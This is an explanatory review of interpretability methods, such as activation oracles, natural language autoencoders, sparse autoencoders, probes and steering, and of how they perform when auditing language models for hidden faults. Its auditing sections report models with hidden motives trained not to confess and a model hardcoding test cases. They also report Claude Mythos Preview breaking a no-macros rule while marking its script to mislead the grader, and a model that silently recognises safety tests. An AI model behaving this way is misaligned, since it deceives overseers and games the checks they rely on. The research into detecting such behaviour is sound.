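The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions a chatbot received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the oracle must give the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 H100-hours for Qwen3 8B and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. The Qwen3 8B figure is about a twentieth of the estimate for a CLT on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B.

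Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that concealed information. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For models that followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier internal method scored 52%. The oracle also beat the best earlier internal method, which used SAEs, on models that had information about the user's gender but denied having it. However, on one of the three tasks, prompting alone outperformed the oracle.

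The oracles also worked on the difference between two models' activations. Given this difference on an innocuous prompt, an oracle correctly described one model's fine-tuning data as risky financial advice. On this task, oracles roughly matched the method by Minder and colleagues without needing its steering trials.

The oracle's readable answers are hard to trust. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that the answers don't indicate how certain the oracle is, and cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines the problem of oracles failing to report something that the activation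 does contain. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%. A question can also suggest an answer, which the oracle then gives whether or not the activation supports it.

To avoid this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation without any question. An NLA consists of two language models. One turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the other turns the text back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. The measure of success is the share of variance explained:

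$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, so a pair that always returned the average would score 0. The NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Like an SAE, an NLA learns to compress and rebuild activations, but it writes free text instead of picking from a fixed list of features.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude, which keeps the descriptions in ordinary language, but many still contain false details. For a passage on Korean history, the NLA referred to a source that the passage doesn't mention. Statements are right more often when they describe the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recur at several tokens. The text can also describe inferences that the NLA made but the model under study did not. An SAE's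 encoder is much simpler, so it is less able to introduce such errors.

Researchers can test a description causally by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed every rabbit-related element of the NLA's description to its mouse equivalent, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then often used "mouse" or "house" as the rhyme, but the steering worked only about half the time.

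### Comparing the tools on planted faults

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the model with the hidden motive to compare an NLA directly with an SAE. They trained both on generic text at the same layer and gave them to agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent succeeded if it showed that the model had learned about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents with the NLA could do this without any training data. The SAE didn't reliably raise the success rate in any setting. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, for example, but none for reward-model bias in general.

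Two details of the set-up favour the NLA. The researchers started its training from the audited model, which had been trained on the Oxford documents, so the NLA could use information about them already stored in its weights. They also changed the earlier grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals. The layer mattered too, as an NLA from a later layer found individual biases but not the general motive. The NLA helped agents explain the odd behaviours they saw, but it didn't help them find significantly more.

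*AuditBench* covers a wider range of faults. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of flattering the user. They instilled each behaviour through example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and could name ten suspected behaviours at the end.

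With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and the best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used an auxiliary model to write the openings of many texts, which the audited model then continued, and it did not use the audited model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have.

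SAEs did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. They showed features for AI governance and for criticism of government, and the agent then asked about these subjects. Other tools helped more:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Generated answer openings | 15 |
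| Generated texts to continue | 15 |

Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and never tested for hardcoding. The features were relevant, but the agent had to infer the right hypothesis from them and didn't. A more capable agent might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the packaging of a tool to matter less as agents improve.

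The SAE tool in *AuditBench* also differs from the method that worked at OpenAI. It lists the top features at each token of 50 generic prompts, leaving out positions where those features have no common theme, but doesn't rank features by how much fine-tuning changed them. The benchmark is therefore good evidence against browsing a dictionary for suspicious features, but weaker evidence against using one to compare a model before and after training.

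### How developers searched their models in 2026

Anthropic used NLAs before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and during the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. In the cases that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, the researchers usually got their hypothesis from the NLA and checked it by other means, including dictionaries.

An early version of Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect, without needing a feature dictionary, that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

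In another case, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem with the answer 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. The researchers then used an attribution graph built from SAE features. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and outweighed a feature for the 92 in the tool's result.

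In Mythos Preview, the NLA found what appeared to be unwritten reasoning about a grader. The model had been told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a variable to its script indicating that it hadn't. The NLA's output described this as a way to mislead the grader.

The researchers also wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 recognises safety tests without saying so. They read NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any of them referred to a test. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, against more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. To check the measure with a direct method, the researchers steered the model using the difference in activations between a prompt that announces a test and one that doesn't. The share of flagged responses rose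 and fell as expected. The measure does miss some cases. On a test about blackmail, it flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model openly said it suspected a test.

Anthropic is interested in verbal descriptions because SAEs and attribution graphs produce complex outputs, according to its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). OpenAI has continued to work with dictionaries. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use SAE features to study the mechanisms behind misaligned answers.

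NLAs haven't made dictionaries redundant, mainly because they take so much compute. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, and each description takes about 500 tokens to generate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, or to run an NLA throughout a large model's training. An SAE needs only its encoder to compute the features at a token, so it could be used to check far more text for a known warning sign, such as the toxic persona.

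## Detecting and steering a concept that is already named

Once somebody has named a concept, they can usually collect texts with and without it and use them to compute a direction for the concept in the model's activations, which doesn't require an SAE. Developers use such a direction to detect the concept, for instance to check a user's request for a known warning sign, or to steer the model towards or away from it.

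### Computing a direction

A linear probe gives every coordinate of an activation $h$ a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the concept is present:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training uses logistic regression to adjust the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 on examples with the concept and close to 0 on the others.

The difference of means is the average activation when the concept is present minus the average when it is absent. It needs no training, and Soligo and colleagues used it to steer misaligned models. If $v$ is this difference and $h$ is an activation, the dot product $h \cdot v$ also serves as a detection score.

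Subtracting the group averages and training a probe can give different directions. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (3, 4) and (3, −2), and two harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (1, −3). The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 0), so $v = (2, 1)$. The harmful requests then score 10 and 4, and the harmless ones 5 and −1, so one harmless request scores higher than a harmful one. A probe can avoid this mistake by giving no weight to the second coordinate, which varies widely within both groups.

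A trained SAE already has a direction for each of its features. The researcher detects a concept by computing its feature's activation with the encoder, and steers by adding a multiple of the feature's decoder vector. Training the SAE requires no labelled examples, but the researcher still has to choose the feature, either from its description or by checking which features activate on examples of the concept. A probe can also take the activations of several features as inputs. If each feature stands for a concept, such a probe might need fewer examples and learn fewer accidental patterns.

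### Detection on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They used activations at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the yes and no examples. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

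The researchers simulated a practitioner who uses validation data to pick a method for each task, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the practitioner's test results. They did this because trying many SAE probes and reporting the best would have favoured SAEs by chance. They measured results by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

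With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder:

| Difficulty | What changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain |
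| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No advantage over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test examples, some in another language | Worse than logistic regression |

An SAE probe can fail on shifted data. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones, because it doesn't respond to the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't indicate this limitation.

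An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% with the last token alone. When they also gave the baselines a learned way to combine tokens, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, describes a recurring pattern in which SAEs looked promising until the researchers found a strong baseline.

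SAEs did have an advantage on mislabelled data. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for ungrammatical text disagreed with many of the labels, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the dataset's labels were wrong. Logistic regression also exposed the errors, but the feature was more accurate than the probes on the mislabelled sentences, probably because its weights never depended on the faulty labels.

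### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test, in which a probe had to recognise harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including those with jailbreaks (text meant to get around the model's safety training).

They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from a different distribution. The test prompts came from other datasets and included new jailbreaks and requests that only look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

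A linear probe on the raw activations reached an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on new ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 SAE features was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team had expected SAE probes to generalise better. They didn't, partly because the SAE discards relevant information. On familiar test prompts, a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than one on the original activations, but on new prompts it scored 0.048 lower. Harmful intent may also not reduce to a few simple concepts, or the SAE may have failed to learn the right ones. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations. The baseline was also so close to perfect that SAE probes could have improved on it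 only slightly.

The SAE did help to clean the data. One of its best features for separating the two groups responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE too. They might have found the same fault without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find a similar flaw in another dataset, then showed that they could have found it by running an ordinary probe on general text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

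### AxBench: detection and steering compared

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested directions for both detection and steering, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each supervised method had 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. A language model wrote these positive examples for less than \$0.00006 each, so the data for a new concept costs less than one cent.

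For steering, a language model judged whether the answer contained the concept, addressed the user's instruction and read fluently. It gave 0, 1 or 2 for each, and the overall score is the harmonic mean. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 scores

$$\frac{3}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 1} = 1.5$$

A score of 0 on any one part makes the total 0, so a method can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept often. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

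| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both uses | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE features, so each concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. This should have favoured SAEs, but the descriptions were often shallow. Using the labelled examples to choose features closed about 90% of the detection gap between SAEs and the difference of means, so most of that gap came from bad descriptions rather than missing features.

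The same change did not improve steering. The linear probe was also among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE features. So a direction that separates texts very well can still be a poor way to change what the model writes.

No method that adds a fixed direction came close to prompting, except ReFT-r1 on the smaller model. Someone who only wants the model to talk about a subject can prompt it to. Steering is more useful for testing whether a direction has the effect that a hypothesis predicts, which a prompt can't do.

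### Choosing features by their effect

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attribute much of the poor steering result to the choice of features. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which make the model produce particular tokens. In Gemma 2, one feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary". Strengthening it moderately had no visible effect, and strengthening it further made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". By contrast, strengthening a feature for hair in layer 22 produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

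Their output score identifies the second kind without any examples of the concept:

1. The researcher applies the logit lens to the feature's decoder vector and lists the 20 tokens it promotes most.
2. The model processes a neutral opening, "In my experience,", while the researcher strongly increases the feature's activation.
3. The researcher finds the listed token that now ranks highest among all possible next tokens, and notes its rank $r$ and probability $p$.

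With $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary, the score is

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

minus the same quantity without the intervention, which is close to zero for a neutral opening. If the token ranks near the top, the score is roughly its probability. The hair feature scores 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. Few features score high as both input and output features, and output features are mostly in the last third of the layers.

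Arad and colleagues then repeated the SAE part of the *AxBench* steering test on Gemma 2 9B. The other scores in the table come from the original benchmark.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
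| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter nearly doubled the score at layer 20, but at layer 31 about three quarters of the improvement over the original benchmark was present before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different sample instructions or an unstable judge caused this. Either could also have raised the other methods' scores if those methods had been rerun. The filtered averages also appear to cover only concepts whose features passed the filter, while the competing averages cover every concept. The results are good evidence for the filter and weaker evidence that SAEs match supervised methods. They don't help someone who needs a concept whose feature fails the filter.

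Later work also suggests that feature selection matters. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report that SAEs come close to LoRA on *AxBench* when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. SAEs are attractive because they don't depend on labelled data, and this procedure gives up some of that advantage. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best choice for steering, and that features pointing in a similar direction to a probe tend to work about as well.

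### Why activations don't determine effects

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a general reason why detection and steering differ. Feature discovery scores, such as correlations and differences of means, use only the activations and outputs that occur on real prompts, whereas steering can move an activation to a value that no prompt has produced.

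The dormant pathways that can mislead DAS show the problem. In the earlier example, the output was the first coordinate plus twice the second, but the second was 0 on every input. A model that ignored the second coordinate would give the same outputs on those inputs, so any score computed on them would be the same for both models. Only steering along the second coordinate would distinguish the two models.

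A score can also mislead when the coordinate does vary. If two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a probe that reads the first will score perfectly, even though changing the first has no effect on the output.

Gradients supply the missing information because they measure how the output responds to a small change in any direction. Guo and colleagues therefore use the same method as attribution patching to estimate an intervention's effect on the log-probability of the right answer. They average this estimate over prompts and call the result the intervention's attribution.

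They tested it on SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, using eleven tasks such as naming a country's language. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to measure effects. For small steering steps, the attribution matched the actual effect almost exactly, while the probe's coefficient was typically more than a hundred times too large. When they switched off single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17–35%.

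The probe's figure is low partly because it read only the last token, and many of the features were active only at earlier ones. In those cases the probe predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong.

The score also affected which features ranked highest. Attribution ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 comparisons. A statistical test of feature importance did so in three, and the size of the probe coefficient in one. In one example, which the researchers picked afterwards, the prompt was "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top feature in the statistical ranking barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

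Activation data may still give useful hints about the effect of steering, although the mathematical result shows that they can't determine it alone. The design of the experiments also made the problem look severe. Each comparison used at most eleven prompts, whose activations can vary along at most ten dimensions, so almost any steering direction lies mostly outside those dimensions.

At five times a feature's highest observed activation, the attribution estimate was off by more than half of the actual effect for most features. Steering often uses large changes, so a direct test like the output score remains useful even when gradients are available.

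### Known and unknown concepts

All of these comparisons start with a named concept. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are most useful when nobody can name the concept in advance. Even a familiar concept like "surprise" counts as unknown if a researcher doesn't yet know that surprising headlines attract more readers.

They first argue that the negative results come from tasks in which the concept is given as an input and the method has to detect it, steer towards it or remove knowledge about it. SAEs start at a disadvantage in these tasks because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, and because chat models already follow instructions well. The probing studies and *AxBench* fit this account. The improvements from better feature selection suggest that the disadvantage in steering is at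 least partly fixable.

They say the positive results come from tasks where the aim is to find a concept. In one such task, Movva and colleagues looked for properties of news headlines that predict reader engagement. They trained an SAE on vectors that summarise each text, selected the features that predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or grouping the texts by topic, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. However, the study examined patterns in texts, so it provides little evidence about how a language model computes its answers.

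Their other main example does concern a model's computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found a "rabbit" feature already active before the second line began, and confirmed with interventions that the model had planned the rhyme. Someone with a probe for "rabbit" could have found this too, but they would have had to think of testing for that word first.

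Peng and colleagues also argue that errors matter less in discovery. A feature that misses a third of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but a researcher can still use it to form the hypothesis that protests attract readers. The researcher can then label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE.

This protects against false leads but not against omissions. If a concept has no feature, it never becomes a hypothesis, and nobody notices that it is missing. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in synthetic data where those features were known. SAEs may do better or worse on real models, but a figure this low casts doubt on whether an SAE's features cover everything a model represents.

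The distinction was also drawn after most of the results were in, so we should expect it to fit them. The auditing exercises were a fairer test because they hid a concept from the investigator that the grader knew. In *AuditBench*, SAEs gave little benefit and simpler tools did better. But SAEs did lead OpenAI's researchers to the toxic persona feature. SAEs therefore have their clearest successes in discovery, but the absence of a named concept doesn't by itself make an SAE the best tool.

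Peng and colleagues have softened their position. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites their paper under its earlier title, which recommended using SAEs "to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". In the revised version, they drop the second half of that title and acknowledge increasingly positive results for known concepts. They also concede that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts has less reason to invest in SAEs.

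### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

The test on harmful intent contributed to the team's decision to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs. Smith and colleagues write that this result alone would not have persuaded them, but that other groups had found similar weaknesses in probing, steering and unlearning. They thought SAEs and related methods, including transcoders, were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. They still expected SAEs to help with debugging puzzling behaviour, which is consistent with the case for using them for discovery, and said they might return to this research if there was real progress on the core problems.

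The team still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. In December 2025 it described a broader shift from reverse-engineering whole models to working on problems with measurable results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with simple methods such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and trying more complex ones only when these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

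## How far features and causal stories carry over to new cases

Training a dictionary is worthwhile only if its features and labels stay useful for new questions. In the best example of such reuse, Ameisen and colleagues computed an attribution graph for the prompt "36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "95". They then extended the explanation to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

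### From one sum to ten thousand

In the graph, Haiku computes the sum along parallel paths. One path handles the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths use the approximate size of the two numbers to estimate a total of about 92. This estimate and the last digit together give 95.

Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself and kept the tens digit. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning.

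The feature for the pair of digits looks like a detour, but some intermediate step is unavoidable. A feature that reads the two numbers directly receives one contribution from each of them plus a constant. If $h(a,b)$ is its total input, then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need to respond to both 1+4 and 2+3, but it would then also respond to at least one of 1+3 and 2+4. The same argument applies to any pair of numbers, which is a reason to expect the same intermediate step in other sums.

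To check, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums and plotted each feature's activation on a grid, with one number on each axis. For these prompts, the grid shows every case in which a feature is active. A feature that responds whenever the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 is active on 100 of the sums. The grids also showed that some labels were wrong. The researchers had labeled one feature as responding to sums ending in 5, based on what followed it in passages of ordinary text, but it actually responds to the pair 6 and 9.

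They then looked at the connections between features. Part of a connection runs through the residual stream at a single token position, and its virtual weight is the same for every prompt. If $d_s^{\ell}$ is the decoder vector with which feature $s$ writes to layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of a later feature $t$, the weight is

$$V_{st} = \Bigl(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\ell}\Bigr)\cdot e_t$$

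For a source in layer 3 and a target in layer 6, the sum covers the decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5. The weights showed that features for sums ending in 5 receive input from the pair 7 and 8 as well as the pair 6 and 9. The graph for 36+59 could not have shown this, since neither number contains a 7 or an 8.

Ameisen and colleagues describe interventions only for 36+59, so their wider account of addition rests on weights and activations. That account has some independent support, because Nikankin and colleagues had already found similar rules of thumb for arithmetic by studying neurons, without training a dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues used a dictionary to add the connections between those rules.

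### Connections that the model never uses

Arithmetic is an unusually favourable case. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so many decoder and encoder vectors overlap by accident. Two features can therefore have a large virtual weight between them even if no text ever activates both. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

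For addition, they avoided most of the problem by keeping only features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. Without such a narrow domain, they corrected the weights using how often features are active together:

$$V_{st}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

The fraction is the average activation of the source, with more weight on tokens where the target is more active. Suppose the target is a feature for names of games, and it is equally active on every token where it is active at all. With invented numbers, three sources might compare as follows:

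| Source feature | Virtual weight | Average activation where the target is active | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisbee | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Tax law | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Start of a sentence | 0.02 | 20 | 0.40 |

The correction removes tax law, as intended. It also puts a feature with almost no direct connection at the top, because that feature is very active on the same tokens. Ameisen and colleagues saw this effect in practice when many tiny virtual weights became strong after correction.

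The corrected weights can also miss inhibition. In Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress the features that make the model decline to answer. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the corrected weight is zero even though the connection matters. The virtual weights also omit the information that attention heads carry between tokens. In the addition case, they describe only what happens at the equals sign after information about both numbers has arrived there.

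### Features that are too specific

A feature labelled in one prompt may not be active in every other prompt where the model does the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". Each candidate feature for saying "during" was active in only some of the prompts, so the dictionary had no general one.

This is feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. Each narrow feature may be easy to interpret, for instance as a particular context in which "during" tends to come next. But someone who saw that one of them was active in the first prompt and inactive in the second might wrongly conclude that Haiku reached the same word in a different way.

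In feature absorption, a related fault, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one, which leaves gaps in the general feature. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty encourages this because, if the New York feature also carries the information that New York is a US city, the dictionary needs one active feature for the name instead of two. A monitor that relies on the general feature would miss New York and Los Angeles.

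Larger dictionaries reconstruct the model's activations better, but they can be harder to reuse. In the "during" experiment, features became less general as the CLT grew. A smaller CLT would help, but it would leave more of the computation unexplained. Grouping related features by hand works around feature splitting on a single prompt, but it makes it hard to follow one mechanism across many prompts, because different features in a group may be active on each. Other researchers have proposed dictionaries that contain both general and specific features, but Ameisen and colleagues say only that this may help.

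### Two dictionaries for the same model

A new training run can produce different features even when the data and settings stay the same. Earlier comparisons between random seeds, including work by Paulo and Belrose, matched features one at a time. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) compares whole graphs. Li trained pairs of SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M from six seeds, then tried to rebuild the graph from one seed using the features from another.

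Matching each feature to at most one feature in a dictionary trained with a different seed recovered 22% of the graph, measured by the squared size of its connections. Writing each feature as a combination of several features from the other dictionary recovered 57%. Only a fifth of the decoder vectors had a good match with a single vector in the other dictionary. A label such as "names of cities" may therefore not correspond to any single feature in another dictionary.

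The graphs that researchers read include only active features, which causes a further loss. For features active in the first dictionary, Li recovered 85% of the connections by combining any of the second dictionary's features, but 47% by combining only the active ones. Most of the loss came from features that fell just short of the activation cutoff. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%.

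The cutoff matters because these SAEs keep only the highest-scoring features. For example, in an SAE that keeps two features, the top three scores might be 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention raises the third score to 3.1, the third feature's activation jumps from 0 to 3.1 and the second's falls from 3.0 to 0. An attribution graph based on the original selection predicts neither change. In public SAEs for two small Pythia models, switching off one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases.

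Li's remedy is to predict all the new scores and then select the top features again. On one public pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error in predicted activations from 0.74 to 0.12, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. But when Li put the predicted activations back into the model to predict its choice between singular and plural verbs, the average error was 0.285 logits, which is worse than both the ordinary graph (0.146) and predicting no change (0.237).

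The features that switch on and off add up to a larger change than the one in the model's own activations, and the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Much of the switching therefore comes from the SAE's selection rule, so a researcher who sees a feature disappear after an intervention can't assume that the model no longer represents the corresponding concept. The problem depends heavily on the kind of dictionary. In an SAE that keeps every positive score, features crossing zero accounted for only about 5% of the change.

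### Fifteen dictionaries for one intervention

Differences between dictionaries also affect steering. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) studies AION-1, an open transformer trained on astronomical images, spectra and catalogue data. One of its inputs is a map of where a survey's software detected objects. Moving this map by 25 pixels while leaving the image unchanged lowered the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79%.

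Kendiukhov trained 15 SAEs on one layer, varying the number of features, the number active at once and the seed. He built a steering direction for each SAE, all the same length, from the features that best distinguished correct maps from displaced ones. He then added each direction to the model's activations and measured how much of the lost brightness estimate came back.

| Direction | Share of the loss restored |
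|---|---|
| Random | 13.4% |
| SAE features, 15 dictionaries | 26.0–74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Difference of means | 64.3% |
| Principal components (the main axes of variation) | 68.1–73.4% |

Every dictionary beat the random direction, but 13 of the 15 did worse than the difference of means. Three seeds at the same setting gave 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. Reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries did better. The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error restored 53.5%. The SAE that steered best had about three times that error, and only a tenth of its features were ever active.

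This evidence covers one concept in one model, which doesn't process language. The concept was also known in advance, which favours the difference of means. The spread between seeds is harder to dismiss. If language models behave similarly, a steering result from a single published dictionary may depend a good deal on the dictionary's seed, and a replication with a new dictionary could give a different result even if both studies are sound.

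### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault

Researchers disagree about where such faults come from. An SAE applies the same encoder to every input and computes all feature activations in one pass. Classical sparse coding instead runs a separate search for the few features that best reconstruct each input. The search takes many steps, so a shared encoder is much faster.

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, blame the shared encoder for several faults, including absorption, splitting and features that never activate. They found that greater sparsity typically makes these faults worse. The faults became significantly milder when they replaced some or all of the encoder's work with a search for each input.

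In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion. They generated synthetic activations from known factors and left certain combinations out of the training data. For example, the training data might pair factor 1 with factor 2, and factor 2 with factor 3, but never factor 1 with factor 3. A method that had learned only which factors appear together would fail on the missing pair.

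Given the true directions, the search detected a chosen factor in new combinations with about 97% accuracy, even with 10,000 factors. When the researchers gave it the directions an SAE had learned, it hardly improved on the SAE's own encoder. They conclude that the learned dictionary is the main problem, because no search can recover the right factors from wrong directions.

The two findings can both be true. An SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together, so a poor encoder could push the dictionary towards wrong directions during training, and replacing the encoder afterwards wouldn't correct them. Training without a shared encoder doesn't solve the problem at scale either. Barin-Pacela and colleagues got good dictionaries this way for up to about 500 factors, but with 5,000, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, an angle of roughly 75 degrees.

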